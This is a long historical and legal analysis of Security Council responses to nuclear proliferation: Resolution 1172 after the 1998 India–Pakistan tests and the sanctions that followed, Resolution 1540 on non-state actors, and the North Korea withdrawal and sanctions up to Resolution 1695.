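| Calls upon | All states | No nuclear explosions |
| Urges | India and Pakistan | Avoid provocations; resume dialogue; take part in talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons |
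| Urges | India, Pakistan and other states outside the treaties | Join the NPT and the CTBT without delay or conditions |
| Encourages | All states | Prevent exports that could "in any way assist" either country's nuclear weapons or missile programmes |

(Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. To weaponise a device is to turn it from something that explodes at a test site into something that a missile or aircraft can carry.)

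The Council used its strongest verb for the demand to stop testing, which was the easiest to meet because India had already declared a moratorium. It used its weakest verb for the restriction on suppliers, which would have reduced other governments' trade. The appeal to join the NPT without conditions was also an appeal to give up nuclear weapons, because the Council recalled in another paragraph that the two countries could not join as nuclear-weapon states.

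The Council stopped just short of finding a threat to the peace, which would have allowed sanctions. In the preamble it repeated the 1992 sentence about threats to international peace and security, but it described the tests themselves as "a serious threat to global efforts towards nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament". It did not mention Chapter VII or Article 25. A lawyer might still argue, from the word "demands" and the International Court's broad approach in the Namibia case, that the ban on further tests was binding. That argument would be much harder to make for the rest of the resolution.

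Russia's position is probably enough to explain the absence of sanctions. Before the vote, its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said the economic sanctions that some countries had already imposed were unjustified on humanitarian and other grounds, and noted that the draft contained none. A draft with sanctions would have risked a Russian veto and perhaps a Chinese one, since China generally opposed sanctions and was Pakistan's main arms supplier. Many developing countries were also tired of the long embargoes on Iraq and Libya. One African diplomat asked IPS why five nuclear powers should punish others for testing weapons that the five already had.

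The United States needed Council sanctions least, because its own law had already imposed some. A unanimous condemnation also had a value that a disputed sanctions resolution would have lacked. But to get unanimity, the sponsors left the two governments free to treat most of the text as advice.

### The charge of discrimination

At the meeting, Council members and guests disagreed about what the condemnation implied for other states' weapons. According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), Costa Rica's ambassador admitted that the Council had not protested against earlier tests, "for reasons of global balance", and said that this should not be a precedent. Gambia, which voted in favour, said that different rules for different states could not be justified. Gabon would have preferred the milder wording of the two presidential statements. After the vote,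 Egypt, Iran and the United Arab Emirates complained that Israel was still outside the NPT and had escaped similar pressure.

India did not speak. Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, spoke last and at length. His full statement is in Disarmament Diplomacy's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998). He said that Pakistan suffered a double discrimination. In its own region, the Council had treated an action and the reaction to it alike, although India had tested first. In the wider world, five states that held more than 30,000 nuclear weapons between them were using the Council to make their own arsenals look legitimate. He also objected that the Council had not let Pakistan take part in the discussion before the vote, although the Charter allows this for a state whose interests are specially affected. (It leaves the Council to decide when they are.)

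Kamal's main legal argument was that nobody can enforce a treaty on a state that has not joined it. This is correct under treaty law, but the Council's powers come from the Charter, which Pakistan had accepted. His claim that the Council was trying to enforce non-proliferation for the first time was weaker, since it had ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991. But the Council had not clearly used its binding powers in Resolution 1172, so Pakistan could promise to respect the Charter, as Kamal did, and still ignore most of what the Council had asked.

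Vajpayee answered in parliament on 8 June. He said it was redundant to "urge" India not to test, because it had already stopped, though the Council had in fact demanded that it not test. He rejected the call to end the nuclear and missile programmes, saying that every sovereign country had the right to decide such matters for itself. He also objected to the mention of Kashmir and to treating proliferation as a regional problem. Long before the tests, India had refused to sign the NPT on the ground that the treaty's two classes of member, and the 1967 date dividing them, favoured the five recognised nuclear powers.

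This is hard to dispute as a description of the treaty. Defenders of the NPT usually reply that nearly all other states accepted the inequality in exchange for something. That is true, but it does not answer India, which never accepted it. A better reply came from states that had themselves given up the option of nuclear weapons. Canada's ambassador said that if the number of official nuclear powers rose from five to seven, other countries would want to join them. He added that the five had not all treated their promise to disarm with the same urgency.

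Vajpayee complained that the Council had ignored the International Court of Justice, which found unanimously in a 1996 advisory opinion that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and conclude them. New Zealand's ambassador said that this duty applied to India and Pakistan as much as to anyone, and that building new arsenals was inconsistent with it. India had identified a real unfairness in the treaty, but its tests strengthened its own case for joining the states the treaty privileges without making the treaty any fairer.

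### Sanctions outside the Council

The Council imposed no penalties, but national governments did. The most extensive were American, under the Glenn Amendment, which required the president to punish any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that exploded a nuclear device. The amendment used the NPT's definition of that term, so it covered India and Pakistan even though they had never accepted that status under the treaty. The original version dated from 1977, but no president had yet used it.

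The law required seven measures. The United States had to:

- end foreign aid, except food and humanitarian assistance;
- stop arms sales and cancel export licences for military goods;
- end military financing;
- refuse government credits and loan guarantees;
- oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF);
- prohibit American banks from lending to the offending government;
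- block exports of certain sensitive goods and technology.

The president could delay the measures for 30 days but could not choose among them, and Congress had written no procedure for ending them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* explains. This rigidity was presumably meant to make the threat credible, but it also meant that Clinton could not offer to lift the measures in return for good behaviour unless Congress changed the law.

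The direct effects on aid were small. India lost only about $21 million in development assistance and housing guarantees, because most of its American aid went to exempt purposes such as child health. Pakistan lost almost nothing, because an earlier law had already cut off most of its aid in 1990 over its nuclear programme. Trade finance mattered more to India. The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, had about $500 million of Indian business pending and expected the ban might eventually affect another $3.5 billion. The ban on private bank loans never took full effect. The administration promised an executive order but did not issue one, so for six months the banks had to interpret the law themselves.

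Fourteen other governments suspended aid programmes, but only Japan's cuts were large. It cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans to India and suspended all its lending to Pakistan. On 12 June the foreign ministers of the Group of Eight (G8), which then included Russia, agreed to work to postpone international loans to both countries, except those for basic human needs. They said they would do the same to any other country that tested. Russia had spoken against economic sanctions in the Council six days earlier, but it was willing to join a non-binding, informal agreement that was worded as a delay rather than a punishment. India's foreign ministry called the communiqué coercive and counterproductive.

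### What the sanctions cost

The two economies fared very differently. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, tracked capital flows into and out of each country in the months after the tests. India's net inflow for April to June 1998 was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or about 1% of its annual output. But India started with reserves of $26 billion, enough for six months of imports, and raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. By October its reserves were higher than before the tests.

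Foreign aid to India barely fell in the first year. The sanctions stopped new commitments, but World Bank projects pay out over four to eight years, so money from old agreements kept arriving. Private investors reacted faster. Indian shares fell about 27% between the tests and the end of the year, compared with 4% in the rest of Asia. Morrow and Carriere attributed most of that fall to the government's budget and trade policies, but they found that prices moved sharply on days with news about sanctions. When the US Senate voted in July to exempt farm credits, the Indian market rose about 12% relative to other markets.

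Pakistan was close to insolvency before it tested. It depended on an IMF loan of $1.56 billion, most of which it had not yet received, and the United States and its partners held up the rest. Reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November. The government cut its growth forecast from 6% to 3.1%. The government caused some of the damage itself. On the day of the first tests it froze all foreign-currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks, and Pakistanis abroad stopped sending money home.

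The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) gives a second, much smaller estimate. It used a model of world trade to calculate what the American measures would cost if Congress let them return. The results were $320 million for India, $57 million for Pakistan and $161 million for the United States. India's government put its own loss in 1998 at about $1.5 billion. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the model covered only American measures, whereas Pakistan's crisis came mainly from the joint refusal of IMF money and the panic that followed. For India, even the government's higher figure was well under 1% of annual output.

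This suggests that the threat was most effective against a country that already needed help from the governments making it. But those governments did not want to bankrupt a new nuclear power. The United States started to relax the sanctions because they had begun to hurt Pakistan's economy. On 21 July it announced that it would let IMF talks with Pakistan go ahead, and American officials said they had never intended to cause an economic collapse.

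### How the United States lifted the sanctions

American farmers obtained the first exemption. Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of white wheat from the north-western states, and it paid almost entirely with American credit guarantees. Congress exempted farm credits on 14 July 1998, one day before a large Pakistani wheat tender closed. In October it allowed Clinton to waive many of the other measures for a year, and he announced in November that he would do so. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* says Congress renounced the sanctions "with dizzying speed". Senator Richard Lugar concluded that it was time to debate the value of unilateral sanctions in general, since the threat had stopped neither country from testing.

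Clinton did get assurances about the CTBT in return. At the UN General Assembly in September, Sharif said Pakistan would adhere to the treaty in conditions free from coercion, and Vajpayee said India was ready to bring its discussions on it to a successful conclusion. Both governments indicated they could join by September 1999.

In October 1999 Congress gave the president power to waive the sanctions without a time limit. Clinton used it generously for India and sparingly for Pakistan, where the army had just overthrown Sharif. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan, and on 22 September President Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), Congress voted in October to let him also waive the separate penalties for Pakistan's coup. Neither country had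 signed a treaty or stopped its weapons programme. One condition survived, because under the 1999 law the waivers for either country end if it tests again.

### The demands in 2026

India and Pakistan have met the demand to stop testing. Neither has carried out an acknowledged nuclear test since May 1998. In November 2025 President Trump claimed that Pakistan was among several countries testing in secret, but he gave no evidence and Pakistan denied it. Both countries' moratoria are voluntary, and either government could end its own without breaking a treaty.

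Both countries went on to weaponise, contrary to the Council's demand. India published a draft nuclear doctrine in August 1999, and Pakistan set up a command authority for its weapons in 2000. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2025 India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. Pakistan's growth is more striking because its stock of fissile material in 1998 was about an eighth of India's, according to the Congressional Research Service. SIPRI also thinks India may now keep some warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, which would go beyond the deployment that the Council feared in 1998.

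The call to stop developing missiles had no visible effect. Both countries flight-tested new ballistic missiles in April 1999, within a few days of each other. India has since built one with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach all of China. In March 2024 it tested that missile with several warheads. India also has submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Pakistan's longest-range missile can fly about 2,750 kilometres, far enough to reach India's islands in the Bay of Bengal. In 2005 the two countries agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. This is a useful precaution, but it fits the Council's appeal for restraint better than its appeal to stop developing missiles.

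Both countries are still making fissile material for weapons. A treaty to ban this production looked possible in August 1998, when the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed to set up a committee to draft one. The conference has never produced a text. India supports negotiations, but Pakistan has been the main obstacle to them since 2009, arguing that a freeze would lock in India's larger stocks.

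Neither country has joined the NPT, and neither has signed the CTBT despite their promises of September 1998. Vajpayee's coalition lost its majority in April 1999, and India and Pakistan fought a small war at Kargil, in Kashmir, that summer. Then on 13 October, the day after Pakistan's coup, the US Senate voted against ratifying the CTBT, which made it difficult for American diplomats to press others to sign. India's record on exports has been fairly good, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan turned out to have sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

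So the two countries fully met one request out of a long list. Soon after the tests, an American commentary, Brookings' *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy*, had already called hopes of a complete return to a non-nuclear South Asia quixotic, because neither country could unlearn what it had learned from the tests. The Council had said it was ready to consider how to ensure that the two governments complied, but it has never adopted a further resolution to make them do so.

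### The exception for India

The next major decision about India's nuclear status went in its favour. In July 2005 President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would seek to open civilian nuclear trade with India. American law barred most nuclear exports to countries with plants outside safeguards. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, had done the same since 1992. Congress changed the law in December 2006, but the group decides by consensus, so all 45 members had to agree to an exemption.

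In exchange, India offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, including 14 of its 22 power reactors then operating or under construction. India chose which reactors counted as civilian. It also offered to continue its moratorium on testing, work towards a treaty on fissile material, and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It did not have to sign the NPT or the CTBT, or limit its weapons programme in any way.

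Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, wanting the exemption to end automatically if India tested again. The first meeting, in August 2008, failed. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise of a moratorium, and after heavy American pressure the group approved the exemption the next day. Its members committed only to consult each other if circumstances required it. The United States and India signed their own agreement in October.

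Supporters argued that the agreement brought India closer to the non-proliferation system, since inspectors would see more of its plants and India would have something to lose by testing. Opponents answered that India was then short of uranium, and that importing fuel for civilian reactors would let it keep more of its own uranium for bombs. They also asked why any country should accept the duties of the NPT if India could have the main benefit, nuclear trade, without them. Both sides had a point. The safeguards and the moratorium had some value, but they were far less than the Council had asked for ten years earlier.

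If the argument about uranium is right, the exemption went against Resolution 1172, in which the Council encouraged states to prevent exports that could "in any way assist" India's weapons programme. Exports to inspected civilian reactors would not assist the programme directly, but they would assist it indirectly, and the phrase was broad enough to cover that. No state was in breach, because the Council had only encouraged states to prevent such exports. All five permanent members belonged to the suppliers' group by then, and each of them allowed the exemption.

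Pakistan now complained of discrimination, as India had before. It asked for the same terms as India, and the United States refused, largely because of Khan's sales. China has built several power reactors in Pakistan anyway, claiming that an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004 allows them. India applied to join the group in 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied within days. China has blocked India's entry, arguing that the group should first agree on common rules for all states outside the NPT. India had long objected to a privileged class of nuclear states, but it was now asking to join one of that class's institutions without the conditions that other members had accepted.

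### Why neither country has tested again

The Council's demand probably explains little of the restraint. India had declared its series complete on 13 May and announced its moratorium before the Council voted. Pakistan announced its own on 11 June, five days after the resolution, when it was short of money and had already responded to India's tests with its own. The timing is consistent with the resolution having had some influence on Pakistan, but the IMF loan was a more urgent concern.

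Both governments may also have stopped testing because they already had what they wanted. India had shown the world that it had the bomb, and Pakistan had shown India that it had one too. Vajpayee told parliament in August 1998 that India could keep its deterrent credible without further tests. Pakistan had apparently tested simple fission devices, based on a design it reportedly got from China, so it had less need to test again. This explanation is persuasive for Pakistan but less so for India, whose largest explosion was supposed to be thermonuclear, with a fission bomb setting off a much more powerful fusion stage. Outside experts doubted that it had worked fully, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to run the tests, said publicly that it had failed to reach its intended yield. India's government rejected this. If Santhanam is right, India has had a technical reason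 to test again since 1998 but has not done so.

Something must therefore have held India back, most likely the penalties a test would bring. The waivers of American sanctions and the American exemption for nuclear trade would lapse, and other suppliers might stop selling the uranium on which many Indian reactors now depend. The nuclear agreement cannot explain the first ten years of restraint, though it has probably made a test less attractive since. There is some evidence that the threat of penalties worked even before 1998. In late 1995 the United States detected preparations at Pokhran and protested strongly, and Rao's government apparently called off a test. Morrow and Carriere suggest that the threat of sanctions may have delayed testing in both countries by many years, though this is hard to prove from two cases.

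The rivalry gives each side a reason to wait. If India tested, Pakistan would almost certainly follow, and India would take most of the blame while Pakistan improved its warheads. If Pakistan tested first, it would face the same problem with a weaker economy. Before 1998 the leaders of each country seem to have been waiting for the other to test first, and that is still roughly their position. Their restraint depends partly on the larger powers, none of which has openly tested since China did in July 1996. If the United States or China resumed testing, an Indian government could test with much less fear of isolation, and Pakistan would have little reason to hold back.

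## 2004: a rule that binds every state, inside the treaty or out

In 1998 the Security Council asked India and Pakistan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes, but it did not clearly order them to. In Resolution 1540, on 28 April 2004, it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, but it did not limit the states' own weapons. The resolution gave India, Pakistan and Israel binding duties on nuclear weapons even though they were still outside the NPT. Of the three, only Pakistan, an elected member of the Council that year, had a vote on it.

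### The precedent of September 2001

For most of its history the Council used its binding powers on conflicts in particular places. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, argues that this was still true in the 1990s, when it set up war crimes tribunals, drew borders and governed territories. He dates the change to Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. The resolution named no country and set no end date. Much of its content came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified by then, so the Council was imposing duties that few states had accepted.

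Few governments objected so soon after the attacks. The Council set up a committee to collect each state's report on what it had done. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate on the draft Resolution 1540, Angola's ambassador praised Resolution 1373 as "the unprecedented step of bringing into force legislation binding all States".

### The Khan network

President Bush asked the Council for a resolution on proliferation in September 2003, before the public knew how far private trade in bomb technology had gone. A. Q. Khan, who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment, had been selling centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, since the 1980s. In October 2003 Italian authorities searched a German ship, the BBC China, and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A Malaysian factory had made them and middlemen in Dubai had arranged the shipment. Libya gave up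 its weapons programme that December and handed over what it had bought, including a bomb design.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the confession added to worries that manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying weapons programmes.

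The NPT was badly suited to stopping this trade. Libya and Iran, both parties to the treaty, broke their safeguards agreements by hiding their purchases, but the treaty has no provision aimed at a factory owner in Malaysia or a broker in Dubai. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010.

The sponsors of the new resolution spoke more about terrorists than about Khan, who posed a different problem because his known customers were governments. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Council that terrorists might well obtain chemical or biological weapons but were much less likely to obtain nuclear ones. Still, national laws on who may make, hold and export dangerous materials would help against both terrorists and suppliers like Khan.

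Varadarajan (2004) reported from the negotiations that an early draft also covered stopping suspect ships at sea. China had that passage removed. The United States already led a group of states that stopped such shipments, but membership was voluntary and by invitation only.

### What states must do, and what they may keep

In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), the Council affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It had used almost the same sentence in 1992 and 1998, but this time it went on to invoke Chapter VII. In three paragraphs that begin with "Decides", it requires all states to:

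- give no support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or the means of delivering them;
- adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of this, and from attempting, assisting or financing it;
- control the relevant materials at home, which means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders, and regulating exports and transit, with penalties for violations.

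The duty to control materials applies most directly to Khan's business, because it is not limited to sales to terrorists. Brazil wanted to replace the word "non-proliferation" with language that covered only non-state actors' access to weapons. Spain, one of the sponsors, replied that states can spread weapons too, and the broader word stayed in. A private sale to a government, like Khan's to Libya, therefore falls under the export controls that every state must have.

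The resolution does not restrict states' own arsenals. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the ban does not apply to an Indian scientist working on India's bombs. No paragraph limits how many warheads a state may have, or forbids it to test them or make more plutonium. Spain's ambassador said the text would not speed up disarmament or bring outsiders into the treaties. The resolution also protects the rights and obligations of NPT members, so the five recognised nuclear powers kept their position too.

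During the negotiations, some states and observers worried that the resolution would make certain states' possession of such weapons look legitimate, according to the Acronym Institute. They had some reason to worry, because the Council did not repeat its 1998 statement that India and Pakistan could not have the status of nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, even though Akram described Pakistan as "a nuclear-weapon State" in the 2004 debate.

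The duties are loosely worded. States must adopt "appropriate effective" laws, but the Council defined neither word. South Africa complained that the draft did not list the controlled items, although the same materials might be found in hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. In the final text, the Council defined related materials as those covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists, but it only called upon states to draw up such lists "when necessary".

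### How India and Pakistan objected, and what they did next

Both countries criticized the draft in the debate of 22 April. Akram asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe laws to member states. He thought a body in which five nuclear powers had a veto was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation. He also feared that the reference to Chapter VII could later be used to justify sanctions or force, and that the new committee might harass countries by asking why they had not joined the NPT.

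India wanted Pakistan held to account without giving the Council more power over India. Its ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, asked who would "monitor the monitors". He said export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries, a complaint India had made since the suppliers' response to its 1974 test. He also insisted that states remained accountable when proliferation was "the result of private enterprise", which Varadarajan took as a clear reference to Khan.

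The day before the vote, Nambiar (2004) wrote in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that India would not accept externally prescribed norms "whatever their source" on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they went against its constitution, interests or sovereignty. Read literally, this contradicts India's duty under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. But he also wrote that India generally supported the draft, and India had sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

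The sponsors made several concessions, including adding a reference to disarmament and giving the committee up to two years instead of six months. The United States and France assured states that the resolution would not force them to adopt treaties they had not joined, and Britain said that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Brazil and Algeria had suggested limiting Chapter VII to the three main paragraphs, but the sponsors kept it for the whole text.

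Pakistan then voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously. In its statement that day, published as the Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Pakistan said it shared the central objective and appreciated the sponsors' efforts. The American ambassador had described the draft as setting a standard for the future "rather than judging past actions", so Pakistan did not have to answer to the Council for Khan's sales. Pakistan never put Khan on trial or let foreign investigators question him. He later withdrew his confession and said he had taken the blame for others.

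On paper, both countries soon met most of the Council's requirements. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, with prison terms of up to 14 years, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. The resolution probably influenced the timing and content of these laws, but Pakistan also needed to repair its reputation after Khan, and India also wanted access to foreign nuclear technology. By February 2026 India was running an annual course on the resolution for foreign officials. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes the second round, which had more than 20 officials from nine countries in Asia and Africa.

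### Reports without penalties

States report on their own measures to a committee of all fifteen Council members, known as the 1540 Committee. The first reports were due within six months. By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported at least once (1540 Committee, 2025). This doesn't mean that 185 states have working controls, because a state may report on measures that it only plans to take.

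The committee records what each state has done in a large table, called a matrix. The committee does not use it to grade states, and the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* cautions that the entries do not prejudge any discussion of a state's compliance elsewhere. The resolution sets no penalties for states that fall short. The Council said only that it would monitor implementation closely and take further decisions if required.

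Other figures suggest that progress has been slower than the number of reports implies. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025) reports that 48 states have national action plans and that 24 states have made 33 requests for help. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a point of contact, but in a survey that the Stimson Center describes, only 34 of 105 contact points replied, and many of them had difficulty with reporting or were unclear about their role. According to UNODA, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, had passed export control laws by March 2026, almost 22 years after the Council ordered every state to have export controls.

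A group of experts helps the committee, but the experts cannot approach a government uninvited or tell a state which of its gaps are the most dangerous. A small country with few officials must therefore set its own priorities among dozens of requirements, and may start with whatever a donor will pay for. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider producing a technical guide. The committee's first, a voluntary guide to export controls, came out more than a decade later.

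Disputes among the permanent members have slowed the work further. Russia insists that the committee has no powers of control or oversight, and the United States accuses Russia of keeping the experts away from training events and conferences. The United States also blamed China for the committee's failure to agree on a programme of work for 2025, which China denied. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) found that six of the nine expert posts were filled in March 2026 and that no chair had yet been appointed. The committee has agreed on a programme for 2026, and it must complete a full review of the resolution's implementation by December 2027.

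### May the Council legislate for the world?

Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, observes that scholars had begun to call the Council an international legislature, though lawyers had long assumed that none existed. He identifies legislation by its general and abstract duties, which apply to an indefinite number of future cases rather than to one dispute. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both fit this description. Talmon concludes that the Council may make such law, but only as far as maintaining peace requires.

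Iran's representative rejected even this, saying in the *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter did not authorise the Council to act as "a global legislature". Its Article 26 gives this argument some support, because it lets UN members reject the Council's plans for regulating armaments. Algeria supported the resolution but agreed that the Council had no mandate to legislate, and accepted the measure only as an exception.

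Defenders can cite the Charter too, because Article 39 does not require a threat to the peace to come from a particular country. Nor does it require the threat to be imminent, though Akram argued that the Council could use Chapter VII only if it was. The text can therefore be read to allow general rules at least as easily as to exclude them, if the rules address a real threat.

The objection about representation is harder to answer, because the five permanent members can veto any rule that would inconvenience them and other states cannot opt out. Nambiar warned that the Council was upsetting the balance between itself and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. The sponsors consulted widely and left each state free to write its own laws and set its own penalties. France's ambassador said that the Council could decide that measures were needed but could not take them in the states'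 place. That freedom makes the resolution less intrusive, but it still binds every state, whether or not that state agreed to it.

Britain and Singapore argued mainly that the matter was urgent, because a treaty could take years to negotiate and terrorists would not wait. They were right that a treaty could take years. States began negotiating a convention on nuclear terrorism in 1998 and adopted it only in 2005, and it covers much less than Resolution 1540. But urgency justifies a temporary measure better than a permanent one. New Zealand called the resolution a "stopgap" and wanted work on a treaty to start at once, and Algeria also asked for a treaty. No treaty has replaced the resolution, and in 2022 the Council extended the 1540 Committee's mandate to 2032.

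In practice most states have accepted Resolution 1540. Nearly all have reported to its committee, including the two whose objections were among the sharpest, and the Council has renewed the committee's mandate several times. Their acceptance strengthens the legal case for the resolution, but accepting it was fairly easy, because governments rarely want private groups to have nuclear weapons and the permanent members gave up nothing they valued. The Council legislated again in 2014, when it ordered states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, but it has never used a general rule like these to limit the weapons that states themselves may build.

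## 1993 to 2017: North Korea leaves the treaty and the Council builds up sanctions

North Korea is the only state outside the NPT that the Security Council has ordered to give up its nuclear weapons. The Council gave the order in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after it first gave notice that it would leave the treaty. By the end of 2017 the Council had unanimously adopted nine more sanctions resolutions against North Korea. The early resolutions targeted weapons-related goods and the people and firms behind the programme, and the last ones banned most of the country's exports.

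### The notice of 1993

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise help it with nuclear research, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). It put off the inspections that membership requires until 1992. Inspectors then found that the plutonium it had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had separated more than it admitted. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea refused the agency's request to see two sites that seemed to hold waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, a procedure for getting access beyond routine visits. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

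On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Council. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, calling on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its obligations. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII or threaten any penalty. China and Pakistan abstained. Pakistan was outside the treaty, and China, which had joined only 14 months earlier, preferred to leave the matter to direct talks.

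Direct talks with the United States led North Korea to "suspend" its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Article X of the NPT, the withdrawal clause, does not mention suspension, and nobody settled what would happen to the remaining day of the notice period.

The dispute over inspections continued, and in May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the reactor's history, which they needed to estimate how much plutonium the country might have. The Council issued a presidential statement calling for consultations. In June North Korea left the IAEA, and the United States began sounding out other Council members about sanctions. Former US president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and his visit led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and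 eventually dismantle them in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors of a type less useful for making bombs. The Council's part was to ask the IAEA to monitor the freeze.

### The withdrawal of 2003

The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002. American officials said in October that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, but North Korea denied having said so. The oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea cut the seals at its nuclear sites, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day.

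North Korea argued in 2003 that it had only one day of the treaty's three-month notice period left to serve, because it had served the rest in 1993. The argument is weak because a notice must state the events that justify leaving, and North Korea's 2003 letter relied on new ones. It cited the country's place in President Bush's "axis of evil" and the American policy of pre-emptive strikes, neither of which existed in 1993. The general view, as du Preez and Potter reported at the time, was that the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April, after a full three months. The treaty's members have never formally decided whether it took effect at all.

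According to *NPT Withdrawal*, an article on the withdrawal clause, the notice period exists to give the Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten the peace. The Council had only one day on North Korea's reading, but three months on the general view, and it did very little in those months. The IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Council again on 12 February. Germany's ambassador said the matter was so complicated that experts should look at it first, according to UN News' *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*. The Council itself did not discuss the substance until 9 April, the day before the three months ran out.

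The United States had spent weeks seeking a statement that criticised North Korea. At the closed meeting, China's ambassador told members twice that his government wanted only an expression of concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Balks at U.S. Bid to Condemn N. Korea* (2003). Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said on his way in that Russia had not asked for the meeting. The Council issued no statement, but its president told reporters afterwards that members were concerned and would follow developments.

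China's opposition was enough to stop a statement, but few governments seem to have wanted a confrontation. South Korea, most exposed to an attack from the North, quietly lobbied Council members against tough language because it feared harming the chances of talks. North Korea had warned it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council was badly divided over the American-led invasion of Iraq, and American troops reached the centre of Baghdad on the day of the meeting. Du Preez and Potter also note that the United States put North Korea on the agenda but did not press for action. They expected Pakistan, again a Council member, to resist strong measures, partly because of reports that it had traded missile and enrichment technology with North Korea.

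China was putting some pressure on North Korea in private, and had reportedly cut off an oil pipeline to the country for three days in March. In August it hosted the first round of the six-party talks among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The Council left the matter to these talks for three years, even after North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to abandon its weapons and programmes. But the United States had just taken action against a bank in Macau that it accused of laundering North Korean money, and the talks stopped that November.

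### Missiles and Resolution 1695

North Korea fired seven missiles on 4 and 5 July 2006. The largest, a Taepodong-2 that some American analysts thought could reach the United States, failed after about 40 seconds. No treaty prohibited the launches, although North Korea had promised to suspend tests of its longer-range missiles. The Council had responded with a press statement when North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998.

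This time Japan, which held an elected seat, introduced a draft with binding obligations under Chapter VII and a ban on exports of strategic materials to North Korea. Security Council Report (2006) estimated that 13 of the 15 members would accept it, all but China and Russia, which wanted a presidential statement. On 12 July, China and Russia offered a milder resolution that did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said he had instructions to veto Japan's draft (Hoge and Kahn, 2006, *New North Korea Resolution Offered*).

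Britain proposed the compromise that the Council adopted on 15 July as Resolution 1695. In it, the Council cited its "special responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" rather than Chapter VII. It demanded that North Korea suspend its missile programme. It also required all states to prevent missile goods from entering or leaving the country and money from reaching its weapons programmes.

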